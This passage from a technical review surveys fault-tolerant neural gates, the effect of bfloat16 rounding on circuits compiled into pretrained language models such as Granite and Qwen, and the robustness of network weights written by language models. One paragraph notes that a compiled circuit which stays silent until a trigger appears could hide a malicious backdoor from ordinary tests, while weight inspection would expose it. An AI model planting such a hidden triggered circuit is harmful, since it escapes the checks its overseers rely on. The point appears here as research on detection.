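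Norton proves that the method works if e is below about 1/(5.44k), where k is the largest number of inputs to any neuron in the original network. The small computer has OR gates with 256 inputs, so copies make it reliable if e is below 0.00072 and make those gates fail if e is above 0.00195. Neither result covers the range in between. Splitting the largest OR gates into trees of eight-input gates would raise the guaranteed limit to 0.023, but would also increase the depth of one step from 13 layers to 17.

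### Gates built on a grid code

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, studied neurons whose outputs each have added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and whose synapses each fail with probability p. They point out that averaging N noisy neurons only reduces the Gaussian noise to σ/√N. This seriously limits a network that has to pass on accurate real numbers. It matters less for bits, because a threshold neuron that reads the average makes errors with a probability that falls exponentially with N.

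Their gates use a code modelled on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Groups of grid cells with different spacings together identify a location. In the mathematical version, the spacings are whole numbers with no common factors. The code stores a number x as one phase per spacing, the fraction left over after dividing x by that spacing. With spacings of 3, 5 and 7, the number 7 has the phases 1/3, 2/5 and 0.

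A decoder compares the stored phases with those of every candidate number. For each spacing it takes the cosine of 2π times the difference between the two phases, and it adds up the results. When the phases of 7 are stored and the candidates are 0 to 9, the scores are:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 | −1.5 |

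A threshold of 2.5 picks out the 7. Noise in the phases lowers the correct score and makes all the scores fluctuate. But the correct score grows in proportion to the number of spacings, M, while the fluctuations grow only as √M, so the right answer stands out when there are enough spacings.

To compute a gate, the network first adds the phases of the two input bits, which gives the phases of their sum without decoding either bit. The decoder then determines whether the sum is 0, 1 or 2, which removes the noise that has built up so far. Finally, an encoder produces the phases of the gate's output. For AND, it encodes a 1 if the sum is 2, and for XOR, if the sum is 1. The next gate therefore receives a codeword with only the noise from the latest encoding.

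Zlokapa and colleagues connected AND and XOR gates of this kind into a network that multiplies two 2-bit numbers. Extra decoders and encoders produce corrected copies of intermediate values. In simulations with Gaussian noise, the number of neurons needed for a given error probability agreed with their equation, in which M grows logarithmically with the inverse of that probability and exponentially with σ². They claim that a Boolean formula of N gates needs only on the order of N log(N/δ) neurons to keep the final error at or below δ, if σ and p are both below fixed thresholds.

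The thresholds come from combining the grid code with Evans and Pippenger's construction for NAND gates. Once the grid code brings each neural NAND gate's error below about 0.0886, their construction can make the whole computation as reliable as required. With ten spacings and 3,000 copies of each, simulated NAND gates stayed below this error for σ up to about 1.4 and p up to about 0.7. Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that both values are around 0.5 in biological neurons. But storing a single encoded number this way takes 30,000 neurons. The multiplier simulation left out synapse failures, so only individual gates were tested with both faults.

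### What has to work perfectly

Each construction relies on some parts that never fail:

| Construction | Parts that can fail | Parts assumed to be exact |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's bundles | Gate outputs | Wires, their arrangement, timing |
| Norton's copies, with wrong outputs | Neuron outputs | Weights, biases, connections |
| Zlokapa and colleagues' grid code | Neuron outputs, synapses | Programmed weight values, thresholds, the step that reduces a phase to its fractional part |

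A single noisy output neuron is wrong with probability e, however reliable the rest of the network is. To get a lower error rate, the network has to output the answer as a bundle of copies or a codeword, and something outside the network has to take the vote or decode the codeword without error.

### Errors that copies share

Voting works because copies rarely fail together. Suppose each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, and a tenth of these errors have a common cause that affects all three. A perfect voter reduces the independent errors from 0.9% to about 0.024%, but it would not reduce the shared 0.1%, even with 3,000 copies.

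A faulty weight is a common cause of failure if all the copies come from the same faulty design or read the weight from the same place in memory. Suppose every weight in the three-copy AND gate is 0.75 instead of 1. When both bits are 1, the six inputs add up to 4.5, the bias of −4.5 cancels that sum, and the gate wrongly outputs 0. The single AND gate fails at the same weight error, because using three copies triples both the margin and the total error. If each connection's error were independent, the errors would partly cancel, and copies would help.

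Correlated noise on the pre-activations is less of a problem if it has a known maximum size. Any errors below Norton's margin of r/2 leave every output correct, even if they are all in the same direction. The probability bounds for Gaussian noise and for wrong outputs assume independence, so they do not cover noise that drifts over time or affects several neurons together.

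## Rounding error and circuits inside pretrained language models

Copies of a neuron don't protect against rounding, because they all round the same sum in the same way. A builder has to keep rounding errors within each gate's margin instead. This is hardest inside an existing language model, where the number format and the layers are already fixed.

### Whole numbers in bfloat16

Floating-point formats store a fixed number of leading binary digits and a separate exponent. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 256. The number 257 needs nine digits, so it rounds to 256. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two:

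| Range | Gap between neighbouring numbers | Largest error from one rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 128 to 256 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 256 to 512 | 2 | 1 |

Adding 300 ones in bfloat16, one at a time, gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Graphics processors usually avoid this by adding in a 32-bit format and rounding only the final sum to bfloat16.

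Rounding causes errors sooner with half-integer biases. An AND gate with 130 inputs should have a bias of −129.5, but bfloat16 cannot represent that number and rounds it to −130. When all 130 inputs are 1, the pre-activation is then 0 instead of 0.5, and the gate wrongly outputs 0.

### When a carry test fails

In long multiplication, the carry out of a column is the number of complete tens in the column's sum. A circuit can find it by comparing the sum with 9.5, 19.5, 29.5 and so on, and counting how many of these thresholds the sum exceeds. A sum of 79 exceeds seven of them, so the carry is 7. If rounding errors raise the sum to 79.6, it also exceeds 79.5, and the carry becomes 8.

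An error of just over 0.5 can cause this only if the sum ends in 9 or 0. A sum of 75, for example, withstands any error below 4.5. A single rounding changes a number between 64 and 128 by at most 0.25, so the danger comes from error that builds up over many rounded operations.

Limited precision also restricts which functions a transformer can compute. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers in which the number of bits per value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. One pass through a fixed number of layers in such a transformer can compute only what threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. These circuits can add, multiply and divide, so the result doesn't rule out a calculator. But a loop with no fixed limit requires repeated passes, as in Percepta's interpreter.

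### What an existing model does to a circuit's signals

Sah's preprint, dated 20 November 2026, describes how to add a calculator to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. Each model has about four billion weights. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

Tracr's compiled transformers leave out normalisation, but a circuit in a pretrained model has to work with it. These models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector at each position by its root-mean-square size before every attention block and MLP. A 1 in the circuit therefore arrives as a number λ that depends on the rest of the vector. According to Sah, λ can vary by a factor of more than 250. A fixed threshold of 0.5 won't work if a 1 can arrive as 0.02 or as 5.

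The MLPs in these models also have no biases. A constant 1 in the residual stream can replace them, as in Tracr, but normalisation rescales it too, so the AND gate's pre-activation becomes λ(x + y − 1.5), which has the right sign but an unknown size.

Each MLP neuron also multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through SiLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. Both sums are proportional to λ, so the neuron's output falls at least as fast as λ² as λ approaches zero. Sah uses this to prove that no single layer of this kind can act as a threshold gate at every scale.

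Attention is another obstacle because many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position. The effect of position on an attention score therefore depends only on the distance between the two tokens. To make a head read the token three places back, a builder has to find a combination of rotations that singles out that distance.

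Finally, a pretrained model already uses its residual stream. Sah tried to make room by clearing the directions that Granite used least. Granite's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743.

### Cancelling the unknown scale

Sah's circuit carries a reference signal of 1 alongside every value x. Normalisation turns the pair into λ and λx, and dividing λx by λ recovers x. A group of MLP neurons can approximate this division, which the MLP cannot do directly.

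Each neuron in the group multiplies its inputs by its own constant α. Its contribution to the result is then proportional to

x × t²/(1 + eᵗ), where t = αλ

This contribution is small when t is far below or far above 2. If the constants α form a sequence in which each is a fixed multiple of the one before, changing λ only changes which neurons contribute most. The table shows this for x = 1 and constants that double from one neuron to the next, with the outputs scaled so that they add up to 1:

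| λ | α = 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The total stays at 1 as long as the sequence extends far enough in both directions. Sah's constants grow by a factor of about 1.73, and the error analysis allows up to 39 neurons per group.

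A threshold gate takes two layers. The first computes a number p that is clearly positive if x is above the threshold and almost 0 if x is below it. The second divides p by itself, which gives a result close to 1 if p is large enough for the group to detect and close to 0 otherwise. When Sah replaced the groups with neurons that used a single constant, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen.

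To move values between tokens in Granite, Sah chose weights for the rotations so that the right distance scores 1. With only positive weights, wrong distances score 0.61 or more. When negative weights are allowed, every wrong distance up to 1,024 tokens scores −0.355 or less, which makes it much easier for softmax to pick out the right token.

The negative scores also let the head read almost nothing when the token at the right distance holds no number. Tokens without a number have a score and value of 0, so the head attends mostly to them, much as Tracr's heads fall back on an extra token. Since every token has its own λ, the head copies the reference signal together with the value, and the next MLP divides one by the other.

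Most of Qwen's layers use a recurrent memory instead of ordinary attention. Sah set the added parts of this memory to forget everything at each step and moved values through the layers' built-in access to the last three tokens. The circuit doesn't use Qwen's eight attention layers.

Sah made room for the circuit by widening the residual stream from 2,560 dimensions to 3,700 in Granite and 5,115 in Qwen. All weights between the old and new dimensions are zero, so the circuit and the language model affect each other only through normalisation and the final scores for the next token. RMSNorm divides each signal by an average (the root mean square) over all dimensions. The new dimensions are nearly empty, so they lower this average, which would make the language model's own signals about 20% too large in Granite. Sah corrected this by multiplying the original normalisation weights by √(2560/3700),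 or about 0.83.

In Granite, the circuit does arithmetic in three stages. The first 11 layers find the two numbers and the operator, and distinguish a minus sign for subtraction from one that marks a negative number. They also check for input that the circuit doesn't support, such as decimals or a chain of operations, and the circuit outputs nothing if they find any. The next 19 layers calculate the answer, and the last ten write it out. The circuit has 1.33 million nonzero weights, or 0.036% of the original model's size.

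### Results for numbers of up to six digits

Sah tested both models on 1,200 addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with positive and negative numbers of one to six digits. The two factors in a multiplication could have at most seven digits between them. The results in bfloat16 depend on what counts as a correct answer:

| What has to be correct | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The digits that the circuit writes | 99.17% | 100% |
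| The first whole number in the model's output | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| The same, with no decimal part added | 90.75% | 99.50% |

Before Sah added the circuits, Granite got the first whole number right on 15.67% of the problems and Qwen on 47.33%. In 32-bit arithmetic, both circuits produced the correct digits every time.

The model's answer can be wrong even when the circuit is right, because the language model resumes generating text as soon as the circuit finishes. For "10+ -8=", Qwen's circuit wrote 2 and stopped, and the language model then wrote a 0 after it. This happened mostly with bare equations. Granite's score by the strictest measure was 98.25% on problems inside sentences and 87.0% on bare equations.

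Carry errors explain most of Granite's other failures. Sah traced every failure in a version of the circuit that wrote one digit at a time, and found a wrong carry in five of Granite's 400 or so multiplications. For example, 4262 × 59 gave 251,448 instead of 251,458. All five were correct in 32-bit arithmetic. Qwen had no carry errors, which Sah attributes to the way numbers enter the circuit. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, and the circuit stores each digit as four bits. Granite's tokens can hold three digits, so its circuit has to handle values up to 999.

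Sah also proved limits on how far rounding can shift a column sum before the carry test:

| Number format | Largest possible error for a sum of 81 | Sums with guaranteed carries |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Below 0.15 | At least up to 81 |
| 32-bit, with weights stored in bfloat16 | Below 0.24 | At least up to 81 |
| TF32, a shorter format on Nvidia chips | Below 0.31 | Up to 133 |
| bfloat16 | 1.43 | Up to 28 |

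The largest product of two digits is 81. In bfloat16, sums above 28 have no guarantee, and Sah describes the low error rate on larger sums only as an observation. Measured errors for sums between 32 and 81 ranged from 0.12 to 0.50, well below the worst case but close to the limit.

Even in 32-bit arithmetic, the proof covers the carry test but not the whole calculator. Sah's programs check the constants in the proofs but not the proofs themselves, whereas Norton's proofs are machine-checked.

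The tests show at least one failure that 32-bit arithmetic does not fix. When the equation came at the start of the input, with no marker token before it, Granite answered only 23 of 32 problems correctly in either format. The first token's vector can be unusually large, and when it is, normalisation shrinks the circuit's signals too far. In the failure that Sah traced, the circuit did not detect the equation and wrote nothing.

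Division is more sensitive to rounding. Sah simulated an eight-layer circuit that divides six-digit numbers, and it was right on all 10,000 random pairs in 32-bit arithmetic but on only 56% in bfloat16. Sah also compiled a purely logical circuit that evaluates formulas such as "True OR NOT False AND True". By contrast with division, both models correctly evaluated all 576 formulas with three truth values in bfloat16, in each of three prompt formats.

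Coarser formats can break the circuit completely. Many users compress language models by rounding their weights to eight or four bits. Rounding the weights of Sah's circuit this way turns the smallest of the constants α into zero and produces errors of 37 and 81. The circuit still works if only the original model's weights are rounded.

For comparison, Sah trained small additional weight matrices in both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples. Granite's accuracy rose from 24.7% to 42.2%, but Qwen's fell from 73.7% to 61.7%. Because training made Qwen worse at the task it was trained on, this is a weak baseline and doesn't rule out that training could match the circuit. An ordinary Python program that intercepts the equations solves them all correctly.

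The paper reports no independent reproduction. Sah loaded the finished circuits on an Apple computer and an Nvidia server and tested them on 600 new problems. On the server, Granite's circuit was right on 598 of them and Qwen's on all 600.

### Effects on ordinary language ability

Sah chose the questions and set the largest acceptable drop in accuracy before testing whether the circuits harmed the models' other abilities. On 4,392 questions from five benchmarks, covering school mathematics, science, logic and medicine, accuracy rose from 56.47% to 56.92% in Granite and from 66.14% to 66.37% in Qwen. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 0.8 percentage points, and every result stayed within its limit.

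The models do not always produce the same text as the originals, though. When Sah had them continue 80 prompts by always choosing the highest-scoring token, the first 48 tokens matched the original model's for 40 prompts with Granite and 62 with Qwen.

An earlier version of the Granite circuit did much more harm, even though its arithmetic was almost always right. It wrote one digit per token, whereas Granite normally groups up to three digits in a token. On 60 school mathematics problems, the model's accuracy fell from 68% to 37%. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that the model newly got wrong. For example, after the circuit wrote 6 and 4 as separate tokens, the model gave 6.4 as its final answer.

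To confirm the cause, Sah gave the unmodified Granite a text in which 1245 was split into four tokens, and it continued with "1.2.4.5 / 15". When the digits were grouped into tokens as usual, it correctly divided 1245 by 15. Writing answers in the usual groups brought the modified model's accuracy back to 70%.

The circuit also has to stay inactive when there is nothing to calculate. It did not activate on any of 10,400 unsuitable prompts, which included news articles, computer code and equations with decimals. Sah points out that the same property would hide a malicious circuit from ordinary tests, since it would have no effect until its trigger appeared. Inspecting the weights would be more effective because it would show, for example, that the residual stream is wider than the original model's published dimensions.

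### Compiling a trained network into another model

*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two related projects that add a whole processor to a language model instead of a calculator. Divyansh Agrawal published both as code repositories. Qwenputer compiles a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B. QwenPU adds a unit for vector arithmetic and can run stories260K, a language model with 260,000 weights, as a C program.

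Qwenputer has inspired at least one other project. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Drew Breunig built an emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor into the same model, which can run Super Mario Bros very slowly. Breunig's emulator is a new construction in the same style, so it does not confirm the measurements for QwenPU.

Running a network as a program inside another network takes a lot of computation. QwenPU's host model processes about 53,000 tokens for each token of the story, or about 25,000 per character, so a 300-character story takes about 7.5 million tokens.

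Chawla and Dhiman reduced this to one token per character by compiling the small network's neurons into the host's layers. Like Sah's paper, theirs is a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The host is Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the small network writes children's stories one character at a time. The known function that the compiler has to reproduce is this trained network.

An ordinary trained network would be hard to reproduce exactly in bfloat16, because its sums are rarely whole numbers below 256. Chawla and Dhiman therefore trained theirs under restrictions. Every hidden neuron is a threshold gate, and its weights are small whole numbers. The compiler turns each gate into two ReLU neurons by Krishnan and Mossel's recipe:

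ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

where z is the weighted sum and θ the threshold.

The formula fails if its terms exceed 256. Suppose z ranges from −200 to 300 and θ is 20. When z is 300, the two terms should be 281 and 280, but bfloat16 rounds 281 to 280, so the difference is 0 instead of 1. The compiler can avoid this by testing whether z is below θ, with ReLU(θ − z) − ReLU(θ − 1 − z), and inverting the answer. The largest term is then 220, which bfloat16 represents exactly.

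At least one of the two formulas always works if the highest and lowest possible sums differ by at most 511. This gave Chawla and Dhiman a rule for choosing the number and size of each neuron's weights:

| Layer | Neurons | Nonzero weights per neuron | Size of weights | Largest range of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 24 per input | −7 to 7 | 336 |
| 2 | 2,048 | At most 500 | −1 or 1 | 500 |
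| 3 | 256 | At most 500 | −1 or 1 | 500 |

The 24 inputs to the first layer are the last 16 characters and eight characters from a memory, which looks up what followed similar text earlier in the story. Each input selects one weight from a table. A sum of 500 terms could still pass 256 partway through, so the compiler splits it into smaller sums that stay exact.

The last layer gives each of the 64 possible characters a score between −128 and 128, so two scores can differ by at most 256. The circuit finds the highest score by comparing every pair exactly.

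In tests, the compiled network produced the same characters as a separate whole-number version, including in runs of 300 characters. These runs are only a sample, but they support an argument that bounds every sum. The circuit had little effect on the host model's ordinary output, with 15 of 16 continuations identical to the original model's, though only 11 of 16 were identical in a version built into Qwen3.5-4B.

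The restrictions appear to make the network worse at predicting text. On 2,000 held-out stories, it needed 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for stories260K (lower is better). It has about 5.7 million nonzero weights, 22 times as many as stories260K. Chawla and Dhiman suspect that the causes include the threshold neurons and the short 16-character window, but they did not test these separately. The stories260K figure comes from its 32-bit version, whereas QwenPU runs a 4-bit version, which may predict less well.

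The merged model is 18.1 GB because the circuit needs a residual stream of 5,632 dimensions and the host has only 1,024. With Qwen3.5-4B as the host, the file grows to about 56 GB, twice the size of QwenPU's file. Chawla and Dhiman report no reproduction by anyone else, and their code is available only on request.

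## Weights written by language models, and their measured fragility

In weight-space programming, a language model designs the circuit and writes its weights. Takehi and colleagues introduced the method in the MIT blog post mentioned earlier. As Goworek, Hickey and colleagues recount in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the MIT team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. Its network scored 517, whereas the best network of the same design that the team trained, for 500 million steps, scored 25. The team also claimed in the post that Astra could work out a network's task from its weights, repair a small language model by editing its weights, and write a network that plays Go.

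### A written network for Breakout

Goworek and colleagues repeated the Breakout experiment three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, they asked it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These networks averaged 515, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. The comparison with training is less convincing, because another group reached about 679 with a better-tuned version of the same training algorithm. That group may have computed scores differently, however.

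Only 815 of the weights in the original network are nonzero, and only six of the 32 neurons in its first hidden layer do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its incoming weights are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its neurons switch fully on or off, much like threshold gates. Two language models independently translated one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that Goworek and colleagues tested.

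Written weights do much worse when no short program solves the task. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 50% of the time. Comparing each image with each digit's average image gives 82% accuracy, and a trained network of the same design reaches 97%.

The repair claim is also narrower than it first appears. According to a critique that Goworek and colleagues cite, the edited language model improved at mathematics because it stopped repeating itself. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* reports a test of the released model, which scored within half a point of the unedited one on three question-answering benchmarks.

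### Twenty unpublished games

Lehmann tested weight-space programming on 20 families of puzzle games that had never appeared in public, so the language models could not have learned their solutions. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The tasks include finding a way through a maze and matching colours within a limited number of moves.

Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic each received a game's source code and about half of its levels, but no solver. Each model had to return Python code that sets every weight of a network, and the rules forbade training the network or searching for good weights. In the feedback condition, the model could revise its answer up to three times after seeing how the network did on the levels the model had been given. Lehmann then scored the network on the withheld levels.

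The main tests used a fixed design with 57,289 weights. This network scans the grid with small filters and then applies one layer 128 times in a row, which lets a signal spread from cell to cell. It also keeps 64 numbers in memory between moves. In a second condition, writers designed their own networks, with up to 150,000 weights. As controls, the same models wrote Python programs to play the games, either with similar limits on loops and arithmetic or without them. The table gives the four strongest writers' success rates on the withheld levels, in per cent:

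| Writer | Fixed design, one attempt | Fixed design, feedback | Own design, feedback | Limited Python, feedback | Unlimited Python, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 56 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 43 | 84 | 91 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 36 | 68 | 87 | 97 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 21 | 33 | 74 | 87 | 98 |

The other five writers reached 6–25% with the fixed design and 14–48% with their own designs. All of these results are above the 4% that a player could solve by repeating the best sequence of one or two actions without looking at the screen. Opus 5.5's results are slightly low because a usage filter stopped some of its attempts to write weights, and Lehmann counted those as failures.

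The fixed design fell further behind as the games got harder. The four writers' networks succeeded in 89% of attempts on the easy game families and in none on the hardest, while their unlimited programs succeeded in at least 96% at every level of difficulty. Most of the advantage of a free design came from choosing how the operations connect. When writers could rearrange the fixed network's operations but not add new ones, average success rose from 43% to 73%. Allowing new operations, such as multiplying two signals, raised it to 79%.

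A language model apparently has to be able to program a game before it can write weights that play it. On their first try, the models produced 70 sets of networks that solved at least half of the attempts on a game family. Of these, 19 used the fixed design and 51 used the model's own. In all 70 cases, the same model's Python program also solved at least half.

Lehmann also trained the fixed design on the levels that the writers had seen. The trained networks succeeded in at most 11% of attempts on the withheld levels. The writers had read the rules, while the training methods saw only examples, so this is not a fair comparison of writing and training. Training on the withheld levels as well raised success on them to 90%, so the design itself did not cause the earlier failures.

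### Programs in network form

The written weights resemble the hand-made gates described earlier. In the networks that the four strongest writers designed themselves, 93% of the weights are exactly 0, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. For the fixed design, 97% of the weights are exactly 0, and 86% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. The writers built NOT as 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) and AND as the product of two signals.

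These circuits generally work the way their writers describe. Lehmann predicted the effects of switching off components in five successful networks with the fixed design, then tested the predictions, and 14 of 17 were right. One network finds its way through a maze with a flood fill, which marks the starting cell, then its open neighbours, then theirs, one step per pass of the repeated layer. Setting the flood-fill signals to zero reduced the network's success rate from 97% to 0%.

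Written networks from other researchers have the same make-up. Lehmann rebuilt 21 networks that Singh and colleagues had a language model write for language tasks. About 99% of their 253 million weights are zero, and 95% of the nonzero weights are small whole numbers or powers of two.

For these games, an ordinary program is the better choice. It solves more levels and takes about 0.8 milliseconds per move on one processor thread, compared with about 36 for either type of network. The main hope for a written network was that training could improve it further, which requires the network to keep working when its weights change slightly.

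### How little noise breaks them

To measure this, Lehmann took 18 fixed-design networks, which Astra, Sol and Terra had written for six game families, and 18 networks that the same writers had designed themselves. Lehmann added random Gaussian noise to the weights once and then let each network play 60 attempts at withheld levels. The noise is relative to the typical (root-mean-square) size of the weights in the same block, such as one layer's filters. Success rates are in per cent:

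| Relative noise | Fixed design, all weights | Fixed design, nonzero weights only | Own design, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 51 | 95 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 31 | 45 | 72 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 20 | 62 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 8 | 44 |

The estimates are rough because the fixed-design networks worked well on only three or four of the six families. The 95% confidence interval for the 31% figure runs from 11% to 55%. Even so, a 5% success rate after changes of one part in 10,000 is a severe failure.

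Noise of 10⁻⁷ is about as small as a change can be in the 32-bit format these networks use, which rounds a number by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. If 97% of the weights in a block are 0, the typical size of the block's weights is only about a sixth of the typical nonzero weight, so the noise is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of a nonzero weight. Most nonzero weights of typical size would then round back to their original values. Noise added to a zero is not rounded away, so it creates more than 50,000 tiny new connections across a fixed-design network. This explains why noise on the nonzero weights alone does less harm at this level, even though its total size is the same.

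Such tiny changes matter even when the network's best action scores far above the second-best. Without noise, the gap between the two scores is typically 99% of the best score. Exact ties occur in only 1.6% of decisions, and breaking them the other way changes only 62 of 5,400 outcomes.

The weak points are earlier in the network. Lehmann attributes the fragility to large multipliers and exact cancellations. For example, the terms in a ReLU AND gate cancel exactly when only one input is 1, so a stray connection can raise the gate's output from 0 to 10⁻⁷. If a later neuron multiplies the signal by 10 million to turn any positive value into a clear "yes", the error becomes 1. The last layer then receives a wrong bit and can choose the wrong action by a wide margin.

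The fixed design gives errors two more ways to grow. It often takes the maximum over a whole row, column or grid, so one wrong cell among 4,096 can make the result wrong. It also repeats one layer 128 times. An error that grew by 15% per pass would be about 59 million times larger at the end, turning 10⁻⁷ into 6. Lehmann did not measure how much each contributes, but rounding errors alone can build up in the repeated layer. For one flood fill, a software routine that rounds differently changed the network's internal scores by up to 10.6. Lehmann did not use that routine for the final results.

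TF32, a coarser number format, changed the decisions of 11 of the 60 written networks and altered 9.7% of the moves tested. TF32 stores small whole numbers and powers of two exactly, so these errors must come from the other weights or from intermediate values.

The 18 networks that the language models designed themselves varied widely in how much noise they tolerated. At a noise level of 10⁻⁷, five lost more than half their success, while another five kept theirs up to 10⁻⁴.

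### Asking for robust weights

The original instructions didn't require tolerance to noise, and feedback came only from the network with its exact weights. Lehmann therefore repeated the fixed-design task, this time requiring the network to keep playing well with noise of 10⁻³ on every weight, including the zeros. The new instructions included warnings against exact cancellations, exact zeros and very large multipliers, and the feedback included a test with noise.

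Two of the three writers succeeded (success rates in per cent):

| Relative noise | Astra, original | Astra, robust | Sol, original | Sol, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 60 | 56 | 48 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 35 | 59 | 26 | 48 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 59 | 3 | 48 |
| 10⁻³ | 5 | 53 | 3 | 41 |
| 10⁻² | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 |

The robust networks tolerate about 10,000 times as much noise, but their success rate without noise is 3 to 8 percentage points lower. Opus 5.5's networks did not become robust.

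### Why reinforcement learning still destroys them

In reinforcement learning, a network plays many games, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful actions more likely. Lehmann trained the 18 original fixed-design networks with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Average success on the withheld levels fell from 50% to 1% after 300,000 steps, and most of the loss had occurred by the first measurement, at 16,000 steps.

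Gentler methods did less damage. A version of PPO that kept all the zero weights at zero and penalised departures from the original behaviour ended at 8–10%, and plain gradient descent with very small steps ended at 22–25%. None of the 132 combinations of game family, writer, method and reward beat both the unmodified written network and a network trained from a standard random start.

PPO could have caused this damage without learning anything harmful. By the first measurement, it had changed the weights by about 10⁻⁴ of their overall size, and success was 4%. Random changes of the same size reduced success to 6%. The gradient descent runs changed the weights by only 4 × 10⁻⁸ of their overall size, and they also did about as much damage as random changes.

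The robust networks should have survived changes of 10⁻⁴, but PPO's first update changed them by about 10⁻³ of their overall size, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the original networks. Success fell from 48% to 10%, and a random change of the same size reduced it to 14%.

PPO also changes the weights unevenly, so the overall figure understates the change in some blocks. In the block that changed most, the first update was typically 1.2% of the block's size, 12 times the noise that the writers designed for. The robust networks also fail when all their weights have about that much noise (last row of the table).

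The relative update is probably larger because PPO normally uses Adam, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the same amount whatever its size. Robust networks avoid very large weights, so the same step is proportionally larger. During training, PPO also chooses actions at random according to their scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This alone reduced the success rate of Astra's robust networks from 62% to 15%, which leaves PPO with fewer successes to learn from. Making the action scores more moderate did not help.

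Lehmann tried only standard PPO on the robust networks, with and without this adjustment, so smaller steps might preserve them. The games are also hard for reinforcement learning because each attempt either succeeds or fails.

Ordinary supervised training, in which the network learns from labelled examples, can improve written weights. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Opus 5.5 wrote networks that sort news articles into four topics, without seeing any articles. Gradient descent then trained them further. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

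| Network | As written | Written, then 100 examples | Random start, then 100 examples | Written, then 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 84.5 | 84.7 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| fastText | 83.2 | 84.1 | 63.1 | 87.1 |
| Convolutional | 83.9 | 84.4 | 45.4 | 86.2 |
| Transformer | 83.7 | 84.4 | 49.5 | 86.0 |

The researchers used another 2,000 labelled articles to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, which would have protected the networks from harmful updates. Topic classification also tolerates small errors better than maze playing does. A topic classifier can add up evidence from many words, so a small error in one weight rarely decides the answer, whereas one wrong bit can send a maze player in the wrong direction.

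### Training the same designs from scratch

To test whether training could find good weights for the written designs, Lehmann kept Astra's design for each of the 20 game families, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the networks to imitate either an exact solver or a Python program that solves the game. With either teacher, the networks succeeded in 1% of attempts on the withheld levels, compared with 89% for Astra's weights. They also solved only 1% of the levels they had trained on, whereas networks with the fixed design, trained by the same methods, solved at least 90%.

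Training these designs from random weights often fails because part of a gate's response is flat, meaning that small changes in its input don't change its output. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a tiny change in that weight would alter the network's output. In nine of the 20 designs, an early step that limits values to a fixed range was in its flat part for every training image, so at least 99% of the weights received no gradient. A restoring layer uses the same flatness to remove errors, so a design that protects its bits well can be very hard to train from random weights. Other runs diverged or ran out of time, and Lehmann does not rule out that a different training method could work.

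The language models could not build on trained weights either. Lehmann asked three of them to repair fixed-design networks that were still almost useless after reinforcement learning. Astra and Sol reached 27–96% success, but they replaced nearly every weight. Opus 5.5 made small edits, which did not help.

### Other tests of written networks

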